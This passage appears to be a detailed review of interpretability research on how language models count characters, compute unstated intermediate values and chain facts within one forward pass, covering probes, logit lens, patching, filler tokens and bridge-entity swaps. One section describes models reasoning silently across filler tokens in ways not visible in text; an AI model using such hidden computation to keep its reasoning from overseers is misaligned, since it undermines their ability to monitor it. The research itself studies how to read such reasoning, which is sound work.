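The model represents the character count as a position on a curve that lies mostly within six dimensions. If 150 counts lay on a straight line, they would either be too close together to distinguish or require very large values. The curve also lets attention heads rotate the current count to align with the width, so that their attention peaks just before the limit.

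Removing these six dimensions made predictions much worse where a line break came next but hardly changed them elsewhere. Inserting the average activity for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

The researchers also used the mechanism to predict a new mistake. Some of the counting heads attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example disrupted the line-break prediction, although it didn't make the line longer. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

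Predicting line breaks requires knowing the length of each token but not its letters. The character count is approximate, with a typical error of about five characters when probes read it from an early layer. This error matters less for line breaks because many words either fit easily or clearly don't. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that several modern open models also predict line breaks reliably, though information about the position in the line usually peaks in their middle layers.

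*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) reports a similar mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The researchers asked the model to write sentences of a given length that end in a given word, such as ten words ending in "telescope". For lengths up to ten words, the model almost always got the length exactly right. They then patched in activity from a prompt that asked for a shorter sentence, which made the model more likely to write the final word early. Patching worked until layer 18, where three attention heads read the target length. The combined output of these heads grows as the sentence approaches its end.

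The model appears to use the same heads when it has to infer the length. In a text with several random strings of equal length, the model stores that length at each string's closing mark. Patching in activity from shorter strings made it predict an earlier end to the next string. The heads represent position and target length on matching curves, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku does.

Probes based on the heads' output also responded near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells. Dunefsky and colleagues did not run interventions on those texts, so the evidence that the model uses the countdown there is weaker.

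### A missing skill or a failure to express it

A wrong count in answer to a direct question doesn't show that a model has no counting mechanism. To show that the model had the right count but failed to express it, researchers must first rule out that their probe was reading the length of the prompt. Dai and Fan did this by mixing the target items with others, so that probes could read the count and the total length separately. The probes recovered the exact count more often than the model answered correctly in only three of the six models.

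A stronger test would be an intervention that corrects wrong answers at many lengths, leaves right ones alone and doesn't supply the answer. No intervention on late layers has done this. Changing the format gives clearer evidence for Llama-3.2-3B. When Venkatesh put commas, line breaks or vertical bars between the ten apples, the model immediately answered 10, so its answer of 14 when they were separated by spaces doesn't mean it can't count to ten.

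Success with written steps is more ambiguous. The steps might express a count the model already had, or they might create one it lacks when it answers without them. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) calls the second possibility the construction hypothesis.

Failures on long sequences look more like a real limit on counting ability. Once a sequence exceeded a model's counting capacity, Dai and Fan could not read the exact count at any point they probed. In five of the six models, the early-layer reading still rose with the true count, but only 30–50% as fast as it did within capacity, so only rough information about quantity remained.

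It is still unclear whether removing the late components would correct the models' letter counts. Datta and colleagues could read much of the spelling from the models' activity, but they did not test this. Such a test would need to report accuracy separately for words that contain the letter once, twice and three times, because otherwise weakening a model's tendency to answer 1 could look like better counting.

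## Word problems solved without written steps

Solving a word problem can require a number that appears in neither the question nor the answer. Suppose a shop has 4 boxes of 6 pens and sells 9. Most people would work out that there were 24 pens, then subtract 9 to get 15. If a model answers 15 without writing any steps but represents 24 internally along the way, 24 is a latent intermediate quantity.

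A model could also get 15 without representing 24. Problems about boxes and sales are common, and three single-digit numbers have only 729 combinations, so training could link such problems directly to their answers. Researchers distinguish the two explanations by looking for 24 in the model's activity, noting where it appears, and changing it to see whether the answer changes accordingly.

### Planning and calculating in the models of 2024

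Some early evidence comes from models that do write out their steps. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained networks the size of the smallest GPT-2 on synthetic school math problems, such as working out how many backpacks a school has. The sentences in each problem came in random order, and many described quantities that weren't needed for the answer. The networks solved 99% of new problems of the same kind and could also solve problems with more steps than any in training.

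The networks almost never calculated a quantity they didn't need, so they must have identified the necessary ones before they began to write. Probes at the end of the question supported this, classifying quantities as necessary or unnecessary with at least 99.6% accuracy on problems as long as the longest in training. When a network did calculate something unnecessary, the probe had usually misclassified that quantity as necessary before the first step. Ye and colleagues therefore found evidence only of silent planning, because the networks wrote out every calculation. The researchers also didn't alter the networks' internal activity to see whether the plan would change.

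Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, studied when a model works out each value in an arithmetic problem. They gave nine open models (3 to 34 billion parameters) problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", along with solved examples that included written steps. Before the models began writing, the best probes recovered B correctly in 29–67% of problems but A in only 18–26%, which for most models was probably no better than guessing the most common value. Once the models were writing, probe accuracy rose above 93% for both values.

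Activation patching in Qwen2.5-7B gave a similar result. Replacing the activity at the written steps with activity from another problem often changed the final answer, but replacing it at the original equations had little effect. Kudo and colleagues conclude that models calculate as they write.

Qwen2.5-7B still got 77.8% of the problems right when the examples contained only final answers, which suggests that models can calculate without writing out steps. Before the answer, the best probe accuracy for B was 69.1%, compared with 50.5% when the model could write full steps. It reached 79.2% while the model was producing the answer. The researchers suggest that B is missing when the model gets a problem wrong. The averages of 77.8% and 79.2% are close enough to fit this idea, but they don't show that the probe fails on the same problems the model gets wrong.

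Another result complicates the comparison with Ye and colleagues' networks. When the problem contained an extra equation that the answer didn't depend on, Qwen2.5-7B seemed to start solving it. Before the written steps, probes read the unneeded value in 44% of problems and the necessary intermediate value in 48%. The two rates differed clearly only during the steps.

### Correct answers without visible steps

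The main evidence for the rival explanation also dates from 2024. Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, told Qwen2.5-72B to answer problems like this one immediately:

E = 8; D = E − 5; C = D + 2; B = C + 5; A = B − 1. What is the value of A?

The values are 8, 3, 5, 10 and finally 9. At the last token of the prompt, probes could find the starting value and the answer in the later layers, but when there were two or more values in between, they could find hardly any of them. Yu suspects that the model guessed the answer from experience.

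He also tested a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had learned to do without written steps as its developers gradually removed them from its training examples. In this model, the intermediate values did appear one after another in successive layers. On five-line problems it ran out of layers before it reached the last two values. Yet it was less accurate than Qwen, which is ten times larger, and both models did much worse when Yu reversed the order of the equations. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

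| | Qwen, usual order | Qwen, reversed | Mistral, usual order | Mistral, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three lines | 99.8 | 89.0 | 78.2 | 13.7 |
| Four lines | 83.2 | 41.9 | 31.9 | 4.7 |
| Five lines | 65.2 | 14.9 | 4.8 | 1.8 |

"Guess" is a poor description of what Qwen does here. The answers range from 0 to 19, and changing any number in the problem changes the answer, so a model that is right 65% of the time must be using nearly all the numbers. It could do this without computing intermediate values by adding and subtracting all of them at once, since 8 − 5 + 2 + 5 − 1 is 9 in any order. That wouldn't work for the pens problem, because the model has to multiply before it subtracts.

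Yu may also have probed the wrong token positions. A model that reads the equations in the usual order can work out D on the second line, C on the third, and so on, so only the result has to be available at the last token. In reversed order, the first line defines A in terms of B, which the model hasn't read yet, and activity at an earlier position can't use later text. A model that calculates as it reads should therefore do much worse on reversed problems, as Qwen did. But the usual order is presumably also more familiar, so the drop fits Yu's explanation too.

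Some models fail before they reach an intermediate value. GPT-NeoX-20B correctly solved at most 12% of problems such as 75 + 16 − 48. Using the logit lens at the last position, Baeumel and colleagues found no more than one of the three numbers in 62% of these problems. They suggest that too little of the input reached the calculation. That is plausible, but the same method often showed only one number in two-number sums that the model handles well.

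### Setting up a problem and calculating the answer

Real word problems also require the model to work out which operations to use. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, tested this separately from calculation in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used GSM8K, whose problems take two to eight steps, and SVAMP, a set of one-step problems. Without written steps, the models were better at writing the right expression than at calculating its value. Permission to write steps mostly improved calculation. The gains below are in percentage points, averaged over four of the models, with the pens problem as an illustration:

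| Task | Correct output | Gain from written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 15 | 62.8 |
| Calculate 4 × 6 − 9 | 15 | 58.7 |
| Write an expression for the problem | 4 × 6 − 9 | 17.6 |
| Write an expression with letters in place of the numbers | x × y − z | 6.7 |

Cheng and colleagues infer that low scores on immediate answers often reflect poor arithmetic rather than poor reasoning. But comparing expressions with immediate answers isn't quite fair. An expression such as "4 × 6 − 9" is several tokens long, so the model can produce it over several forward passes, and it never has to compute 24. The expression is itself a short set of written steps, which may be why letting the model write more steps helped so little. The models also often set up the problems incorrectly. With letters in place of numbers and no other written steps, Llama 3 8B got 45.7% of the expressions right and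 Qwen2.5-32B got 76.8%.

To test whether the two skills are also separate within one forward pass, the researchers traced simple problems through Llama 3 8B. In a typical pair of problems, someone has 5 apples and buys 3 in one version but eats 3 in the other. Information about the operation reached the last token position around layers 13 and 14, information about the numbers arrived in layers 15 and 16, and MLP layers began to calculate the answer at layer 18. Feucht and colleagues found addition neurons in the same layer of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B.

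Patching experiments support this order. The researchers took activity from a problem that requires 5 + 3 and inserted it into one that requires 11 − 7. At layer 14, this raised the probability of 18, which is 11 + 7, so the patch had carried over the addition but not the numbers. At layer 18, the patch produced 8, the answer to the first problem. Inserting activity from a problem that requires x − y into one that requires 5 + 3 moved the model's preference from 8 to 2, which is 5 − 3, even when the two stories had nothing in common.

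This is good evidence that Llama represents the operation separately from the numbers and the story. But a problem with one operation has no intermediate result, so these experiments can't show that the model would represent one, such as 24. The team focused on problems with one or two steps because models often fail longer ones in a single pass.

### Holding a 9 without writing it

The parts of a network that add 4 and 5 normally make it more likely to output "9", which is wrong when the sum is only an intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues examined this problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku using the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which the model correctly completes with 27.

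In the attribution graph, the features for 4 + 5 have two opposite effects. They directly promote the output "9", as they would in a plain sum. When other features recognize the type of expression, the features for 4 + 5 also activate features that use the 9 in the multiplication. The model can thus reuse its addition features without outputting their result. Lindsey and colleagues say this graph suggests a general strategy. The evidence is weaker than for the *Polymer* citation, because the graph covers a single prompt and they don't report an intervention on it.

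### Filler tokens and repeated problems

Filler tokens are tokens such as dots or "1 2 3 4" placed between the question and the answer. They might help a model that needs more computation before it answers, even if they mean nothing. Each one gives the network another position at which to process the question, and attention can carry the results to the answer position. Filler tokens don't add layers, so the longest possible chain of operations stays the same. They should therefore help most when the model can do parts of the work in parallel.

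Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common benchmarks when given filler tokens, but left open whether larger models would. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that many newer models do. On fairly easy competition math problems solved without written steps, filler tokens raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51%.

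Greenblatt's checks make it less likely that the filler just acts as a cue that the question deserves a careful answer. When the filler was a count to 300, accuracy was 51.1% with his usual explanation of the filler, 50.4% with no explanation, and 51.1% when the prompt described the numbers as distractor tokens.

Repeating the problem can also help, possibly for an additional reason. By the second copy, the model has already read the whole problem, so it can process each sentence using information that originally came after it. In Yu's reversed problems, for example, the second "A = B − 1" would follow the definition of B. Repetition should therefore be especially useful when a problem gives its facts in an awkward order.

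### What the filler positions contain

In *Reading Between the Dots* (July 2026), Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks looked inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, while the models used filler. They wanted to know whether an observer could follow reasoning that leaves no trace in the text. One task gave the models a short system of equations, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and then asked a question such as "what is 3da − 79?" The chain of values in this example is 51, 102, 81, 243 and 164. With filler, DeepSeek's accuracy on this task rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%.

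Filler made of dots, counting or the alphabet helped about equally on a simpler addition task, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as one would expect if the extra positions have to use information from the question. Filler also helped Kimi K2.5, a model trained in written reasoning, when the researchers suppressed that reasoning. The model could also produce the filler itself.

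The logit lens gives the most direct answer to the question about the 24. Without filler, the intermediate values of DeepSeek's chain appeared at the answer position within a single pass, with earlier values in earlier layers. With 25 dots as filler, the same values appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before it was written. These patterns are averages over 500 problems per condition, and the researchers compared them by eye.

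The variable names were meaningless and the numbers random, so the model can't have produced these results by recalling the answer to a familiar story. It also couldn't get the answer by adding up all the numbers in the prompt, because the chain includes multiplication. On problems that DeepSeek got right with filler, the middle value (81 in the example) was among the two strongest numbers at the filler positions 82% of the time. Brauer and colleagues found it without labels or a trained probe, by summing the logit lens scores over the dots and the second half of the layers after subtracting the average across problems.

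To test whether the model uses this activity, the researchers replaced what later positions read from the dots with the corresponding activity from another problem that had the same final calculation but different middle values. The other problem's answer rose from about 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of tokens. The model's output changed in 35% of cases, but it became the other problem's answer in only 6%. The dots do affect the output, but the model must also get much of its information elsewhere, and many of the swaps disrupted the calculation without producing the other problem's answer.

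This design can't determine whether the swap transferred the middle value or the finished answer. For example, the activity might come from a problem with 5 boxes of 6 pens and 9 sold, and go into a second problem that also has 9 sold. An output of 21 could mean that the swap transferred the 30 and the model subtracted 9, or that the swap transferred the 21. If the second problem had 4 pens sold instead, transferring the 30 would produce 26, and transferring the finished answer would produce 21.

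In a related experiment, DeepSeek answered questions that add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. It represented the first number mainly in the early dots, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. The researchers then swapped dots between pairs of questions that differed in only one of the two facts. Swapping only the dots where they could read the first number had 93% of the effect of swapping all of them, while swapping the remaining dots did little. The sum appeared elsewhere, so the swap probably transferred the number rather than the finished answer. When the model was wrong, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing.

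Simple problems with clear intermediate numbers are the easiest case for this method, and it can't see a value that the model stores in a form unrelated to any word. (The next section describes J-lens experiments on silent reasoning, including swaps of intermediate values.)

### Models trained to reason in hidden states

Some experimental models produce a series of vectors before they answer, instead of meaningless tokens, and feed each vector back in as the next input. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) studies CODI, a method for training such models. CODI trains the same network to solve problems both with written steps and with a fixed number of vectors, and pushes the network's activity just before the answer to be similar in both cases. The network in the study had three layers and used six vectors.

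The task was to multiply a running value by the next number, add 1 and keep the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the running value goes from 3 to 13 to 16. On problems with two such steps, the logit lens decoded the intermediate value (13 here) at all six vectors. The last input went directly to the answer position by a separate route.

The researchers also used patching. They changed the second input, which normally made the answer wrong, and then restored the original activity at one position. Restoring it just before the first vector, after the second layer, corrected every answer, and restoring it at either of the first two vectors also had a large effect. Restoring it at the later vectors had no effect, although the intermediate value could still be read there.

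On three-step problems, the network formed both intermediate values. On problems with four or more steps, only the last one or two intermediate values were readable, even when the problem had 31 steps. Allowing up to 20 vectors didn't produce a longer chain of intermediate values.

Many of the skipped values barely affect the answer, so skipping them doesn't necessarily mean that the network was guessing. Multiplying by 10, for example, turns 13 and 18 into 130 and 180, which both leave a remainder of 30 when divided by 50. After that, it doesn't matter which of the two the running value was. About 59% of the possible multipliers lose information this way, so a network can often predict the result from the last few inputs and a rough summary of the rest.

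When Liang and Pan divided by a prime number such as 41, no multiplier lost information. Accuracy dropped sharply, and even the last intermediate value was no longer readable. They found the same contrast in a task without arithmetic, where they could directly control how much information each step discarded. A high score on long chains is therefore weak evidence that a model follows every step, unless the problems are built so that every earlier value still affects the answer.

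## Two-hop questions answered inside one forward pass

Completing the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" requires knowing that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call each fact lookup a hop and the unstated middle answer, Texas, the bridge entity. The bridge entity is like an intermediate result in an arithmetic word problem, except that the model has to recall it rather than calculate it.

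In the simplest account, the two hops happen in different parts of the network. Early layers work out Texas at the position of the word "Dallas", attention copies it to the end of the prompt, and later layers look up its capital. A model could also answer without working out Texas if its training text often mentioned Dallas and Austin together.

### Looking for each hop separately

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of each hop in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

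For the first hop, they compared this prompt with one that named a different song, such as "Thriller". They applied the logit lens at the end of the song's title and checked whether Stevie Wonder's name was more probable after "Superstition". In the later layers, the name was more probable in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. For the second hop, they changed the model's internal activity to make the name even more probable, then checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They did in 60% of cases, again compared with 50% by chance.

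Both signs appeared together in about 40% of cases, compared with the 25% expected by chance. This doesn't show that the hops are linked, because two unrelated effects with frequencies of 70% and 60% would coincide 42% of the time. The tests also count a tiny shift in the right direction the same as a large one.

The averages combine question types with very different results. For up to 23% of the types, both signs appeared in more than 80% of cases. Larger models showed clearer signs of the first hop but not of the second. Yang and colleagues caution that this pathway may not be the main one determining the answer. They also looked for it in only a few places, so they may have underestimated how often models use it.

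### A second hop that starts too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, compared two-hop questions a model got right with ones it got wrong despite knowing both facts. They tested six Llama and Pythia models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped a prompt like this one if the model still answered Yoko Ono without the word "Imagine" or without "the performer of".

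Researchers can read a model's internal activity with Patchscopes, a method that inserts the activity into a second prompt. That prompt lists a few names with short descriptions and ends with a placeholder, which the inserted activity replaces. If activity from the word "Imagine" makes the model describe John Lennon, that activity must contain enough information to identify him.

In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the researchers could read the bridge entity at the word "Imagine" in 46% of the questions that the model got right, starting at layer 8.9 on average. They could read the answer at the last token in 74% of these questions, starting at layer 13.5 on average. On average, the bridge entity therefore appeared before the answer, as the simple account predicts.

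When the model got the question wrong, the bridge entity was readable just as often but first appeared three layers later. The researchers suspect that the layers remaining after this delay may not contain the knowledge needed for the second hop. But the delay was smaller in the other models, and in two of them the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong.

They tested this explanation mainly by back-patching. They ran a prompt, recorded the activity at one position in a later layer, then ran the prompt again with that activity inserted at the same position in an earlier layer, so that the layers in between processed it a second time. This corrected 32–66% of the model's wrong answers, depending on the model and the position.

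These figures may overstate how often lateness was the problem, because they count a question as fixed if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer network has 496 pairs, and a few could produce the right answer by chance. It is more informative to look at which pairs worked. In Llama 2 13B, back-patching at the last token worked best when the researchers moved activity from upper layers to lower ones, which gives the network the most extra layers for the second hop.

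### From Texas to California

Back-patching moves all the activity at a position, so it can't show that the model uses the bridge entity in particular. Lindsey and colleagues tested this more directly in Claude 3.5 Haiku by changing only the features for Texas.

The attribution graph for the Dallas prompt has two branches. In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. In the other, features for the word "capital" activate features that make the model more likely to name a capital. Both branches promote "Austin". The shortcut mentioned earlier is a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

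The researchers suppressed groups of features in the model itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but not the capital-naming features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the capital-naming features made it complete the sentence with something other than a capital. Replacing the Texas features with those for California, as described earlier, made it answer "Sacramento". Similar replacements needed a stronger intervention when the new place was not a US state.

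The answer "Sacramento" shows that the path through the state can determine the output even though the direct link exists. It doesn't show how much each path normally contributes, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate the California features.

### Reading and swapping silent steps in Claude

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, extends this kind of test to many more questions and newer models. The researchers used the J-lens, which lists the words that a model's activity makes it more likely to write. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the "spider" component of the activity for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

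They repeated this on 50 two-hop prompts, each time replacing the bridge entity with a random one of the same kind. The answer matching the new entity became the model's top prediction in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swaps of the bridge entity (such as "spider") took effect earlier than swaps of the answer (such as "8"), by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model uses the bridge entity in a second hop to compute the answer. If swapping "spider" changed the answer directly, because its direction overlapped with the direction for "8", both kinds of swap should work in the same layers.

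The researchers also built a representation of each bridge entity without the lens, by averaging the activity over prompts that hint at the entity in different ways. Only about 10–15% of its variance lay along J-lens directions. Swapping only the part along those directions changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the rest did so in 28%. The second figure fell to 6% when they held the entity's J-lens directions at their normal values. Most of the effect on the answer therefore comes from a small part of the representation.

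A calculation with two intermediate results showed the same kind of order. When Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the lens's list first, followed by 42 and then the answer, 49. Activation patching had its effects at the same depths.

For the second hop to work, the model must be able to look up different facts about the same bridge entity. The researchers tested this with prompts that named the entity outright. Replacing "France" with "China" in the model's internal activity changed its answers to Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language and Asia for the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words, possibly because the model represents small numbers in a form that the lens doesn't detect.

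### Suppressing the silent steps

In a broader test, the researchers set the ten strongest J-lens components at each position to zero across a band of layers in Sonnet 4.5. They kept any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid simply deleting the answer. With the widest band, accuracy on the two-hop questions fell from almost perfect to near zero.

The effect on other tasks varied. Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before on the multiple-choice test MMLU, and it could still find answers in a passage, classify sentiment and judge whether a sentence was grammatical. On analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets, a simple cipher and the trivia test TriviaQA, it fell well below an intact Haiku 4.5. On the word problems in GSM8K, it lost much less accuracy when it wrote out its steps than when it answered immediately.

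According to *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, recalling simple facts doesn't depend on this activity. The TriviaQA result fits poorly with that claim, since many TriviaQA questions require recalling only one fact. Suppression may therefore disrupt open-ended recall as well as the chaining of facts, which makes it weaker evidence about two-hop reasoning than the swaps. Still, the MMLU result means that a model can keep its score on a knowledge test after losing nearly all its ability to chain facts silently.

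### Objections and a replication

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internal workings of language models, for a public review. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) is convinced that models store intermediate results in this way but considers another explanation for the two-hop swaps. The representation of "Paris" might be roughly that of "France" plus a direction for capital cities. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne could then recognize in parallel that the answer is French and that it is a capital, and add the two representations. Swapping the representation of France for that of another country would change the answer even though the model never looked up a capital.

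Nanda thinks this is unlikely in Claude, because swapping the bridge entity worked better than swapping the answer in the middle layers. But when Nanda and two junior researchers tried to replicate the experiment in Qwen 3.6 27B, a weaker open model, swapping the answer worked consistently better. Nanda suspects their questions were too easy and relied on pairs like France and Paris. The arithmetic result also failed to replicate, perhaps because of a mistake or because Qwen is less capable, though several of the paper's other findings did replicate. The evidence for two successive lookups is therefore much stronger for Claude than for Qwen.

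The newsletter article *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* describes other objections from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel. Hoel points out that the older logit lens already reveals much of the same structure. He also argues that open models lack the clear division into early, middle and late layers that Anthropic reports. Neither objection accounts for the results of the swaps in Claude, but if the second is right, researchers can't assume that a given hop happens in the same part of every network.

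### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

The simple account has more trouble with longer chains. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, studied questions with two, three and four hops in GPT-J and Llama3-8B. They selected questions that the model answered correctly, along with every single fact in the chain. Using Patchscopes, they looked for the earliest layer at which they could read each entity. The averages below are for the first bridge entity at the end of the question's subject (such as "Dallas") and for the answer at the last token:

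| | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, first bridge entity | 4.6 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Llama3-8B, answer | 10.1 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-J, first bridge entity | 4.4 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| GPT-J, answer | 8.4 | 5.1 | 9.5 |

On two-hop questions, the bridge entity becomes readable before the answer, as expected. But with four hops, the answer became readable in Llama3-8B before the first bridge entity did, which shouldn't happen if the model needs each entity to find the next. GPT-J's averages show no such reversal, though only 42 of its four-hop questions qualified. Liu and colleagues report that reversals on individual questions became more common with more hops.

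One proposal is that early layers recall many related facts at once, including likely answers, and that attention in later layers selects the information needed to answer the question. If so, working hop by hop would be only the most likely pattern, and a model could sometimes go straight to the answer.

The researchers also corrupted the early activity at different positions to test whether the early answer influences the output. In GPT-J, corruption at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than corruption at the subject, especially on questions with more hops. In Llama3-8B, corruption at the last few tokens mattered much less than corruption at the subject. Llama3-8B, which shows the reversal most clearly, therefore seems to rely least on the early answer.

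The early answer could also be a guess. If a question asks for a continent, only a few answers are possible, and a model may favour a common one from the start. Biran and colleagues excluded prompts that a model could answer without the subject, while Liu and colleagues required only that the model answer the whole question and its parts correctly. Patchscopes may also make entities seem to appear earlier than they do. Activity taken from layer 4 passes through many more layers in the second prompt, and those layers could complete a hop that the original run had not yet made.

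### Several candidates at once

Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, argue that models process several candidate bridge entities together. This challenges another assumption of the simple account, that a model settles on one bridge entity before it starts the second hop. Asked for the first letter of the colour of a banana, a model might represent yellow strongly and brown and green more weakly. It would then favour the letters y, b and g in that order.

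They tested this idea on 6,547 questions about celebrities' birthplaces, such as the calling code of the country where someone was born. They used four Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. At each layer, they applied the logit lens to get a logit for each of 117 countries, then tried to predict the logits of all the possible answers in the last layer:

A₂ = Q × A₁

Here A₁ is the list of country logits, A₂ is the list of answer logits, and Q is a matrix that depends only on what the question asks about the country. From about two thirds of the way through the network, this formula explained, on average, more than half of the variation in the answer logits. In the middle layers, the country logits predicted the final answers better than the answers' own logits did.

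The researchers then asked the models about 100 invented people, whose birthplaces couldn't have been in the training data. The matrices fitted to real people still explained over 30% of the variation on average, so the models seem to derive an answer in much the same way even when the countries are only guesses based on a name.

This evidence is correlational, because Shalev and colleagues didn't change the candidates to see whether the answers changed too. A name might activate Mexico and the peso separately but to similar degrees. The swaps in Claude are better evidence that the answer depends on the bridge entity, but they replace one entity with another, so they don't show whether weaker candidates also contribute.

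Parallel candidates fit the order in the simple account, since the country logits rise first and then fall as the answer logits rise. But they make a correct answer weaker evidence that the model completed the first hop. A model that still has both Canada and the United States as candidates for someone's birthplace can get the calling code right, because both countries use 1.

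## When models know both facts but do not combine them

A language model may know who performed a song and whom that performer married, yet give the wrong name when asked for the spouse of the song's performer. Researchers call this the compositionality gap. Biran and colleagues suspected that some of these failures happen because the second hop starts too late, in layers that lack the fact it needs. This is hard to check in an ordinary model because nobody knows exactly which facts its training text combined. Several teams have therefore taught models invented facts under controlled conditions.

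### Two invented facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 people and gave each a spouse with a city of birth. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The test question was "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

For 450 of the couples, the training data included both single facts and the combined question, answered with and without written steps, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, it included only the single facts. Each question appeared in 30 wordings to encourage the models to learn the fact and not just one phrasing of it.

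Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the individual facts. On questions about the 243 test couples that required combining two facts, they did well when they wrote out their steps but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Throughout training, the two open models gave the correct city about the same low probability as answers shuffled at random between questions.

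The team then tried two remedies on Llama 3 8B. A forward pass can use the second fact only if it is stored in later layers than the ones where the model finds the bridge entity. If facts were spread evenly across the layers, they would be in the right order about half the time, so the order alone can't explain a complete failure. The researchers still forced the right order by training the marriages into the first 12 or so layers and the birthplaces into the next 12. Accuracy stayed near chance when the model answered without writing out its steps.

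They also added a training signal that rewarded the model for representing the spouse in layer 10. The model learned to do this for the training couples but not for the test couples. The remedy therefore failed at the first hop, so it doesn't show whether the model could have completed the second hop if it had found the spouse.

### One invented fact and one natural fact

The result changed when Balesni and colleagues invented only the first fact. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model could know from its original training who created Scala.

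Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly without writing out steps. It knew over 99% of the invented facts but only about 65% of the natural ones, so it would have scored about 65% even if it had combined every pair of facts it knew. The model had not read about the people in the invented facts before fine-tuning, and it saw no combined questions during fine-tuning, so the result is strong evidence that it can combine facts without writing out steps, though it usually didn't.

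Llama also had some success with two invented facts when they appeared in the same training document. This is weaker evidence that it combined them, because the model could have learned only that Russ and Showing go together. When facts about ten other couples separated the two, accuracy fell back to chance. Putting both facts in the prompt also worked, even among facts about ten other couples. The model can then attend to both facts in the text, so it doesn't have to retrieve either from its weights.

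### Why the second fact is out of reach

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, found a likely reason in small eight-layer transformers trained from scratch. The training data contained 40,000 invented facts linking 2,000 entities, and many two-hop questions that used 95% of those facts. The network saw the other 5%, the isolated facts, only on their own.

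After about 14,000 training steps, the network had learned over 99% of its training data but correctly answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions. With about 50 times as much training, it correctly answered nearly all new combinations of the non-isolated facts. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking. The network never learned to combine two isolated facts, even after 2 million steps.

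The logit lens and activation patching showed that, early in training, the network mostly linked each question directly to its answer. Later in training, the layers up to layer 5 found the bridge entity, and the layers above used it to look up the answer. Those upper layers needed their own copy of the second fact, because a forward pass can't return to an earlier layer. Nothing in training pushed the network to make that copy for isolated facts.

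Wang and colleagues explain the delay by comparing how much each method must store. With N non-isolated facts and φ training questions per fact, the amounts are:

direct links = N + φN

two lookups ≤ 2N

With 38,000 facts and φ = 7.2, a network must store 311,600 items if it uses direct links, but at most 76,000 if it uses two lookups. The researchers think that training gradually favours the method that stores fewer items. Consistent with this, networks generalized sooner when φ was higher, but not when more facts were added at the same φ.

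A second task supports the explanation. When the network had to compare a property of two entities, such as their ages, it eventually succeeded with isolated facts too. Neither lookup depends on the other, so the lower layers can do both in parallel and the network needs only one copy of each fact.

### Reusing the same layers

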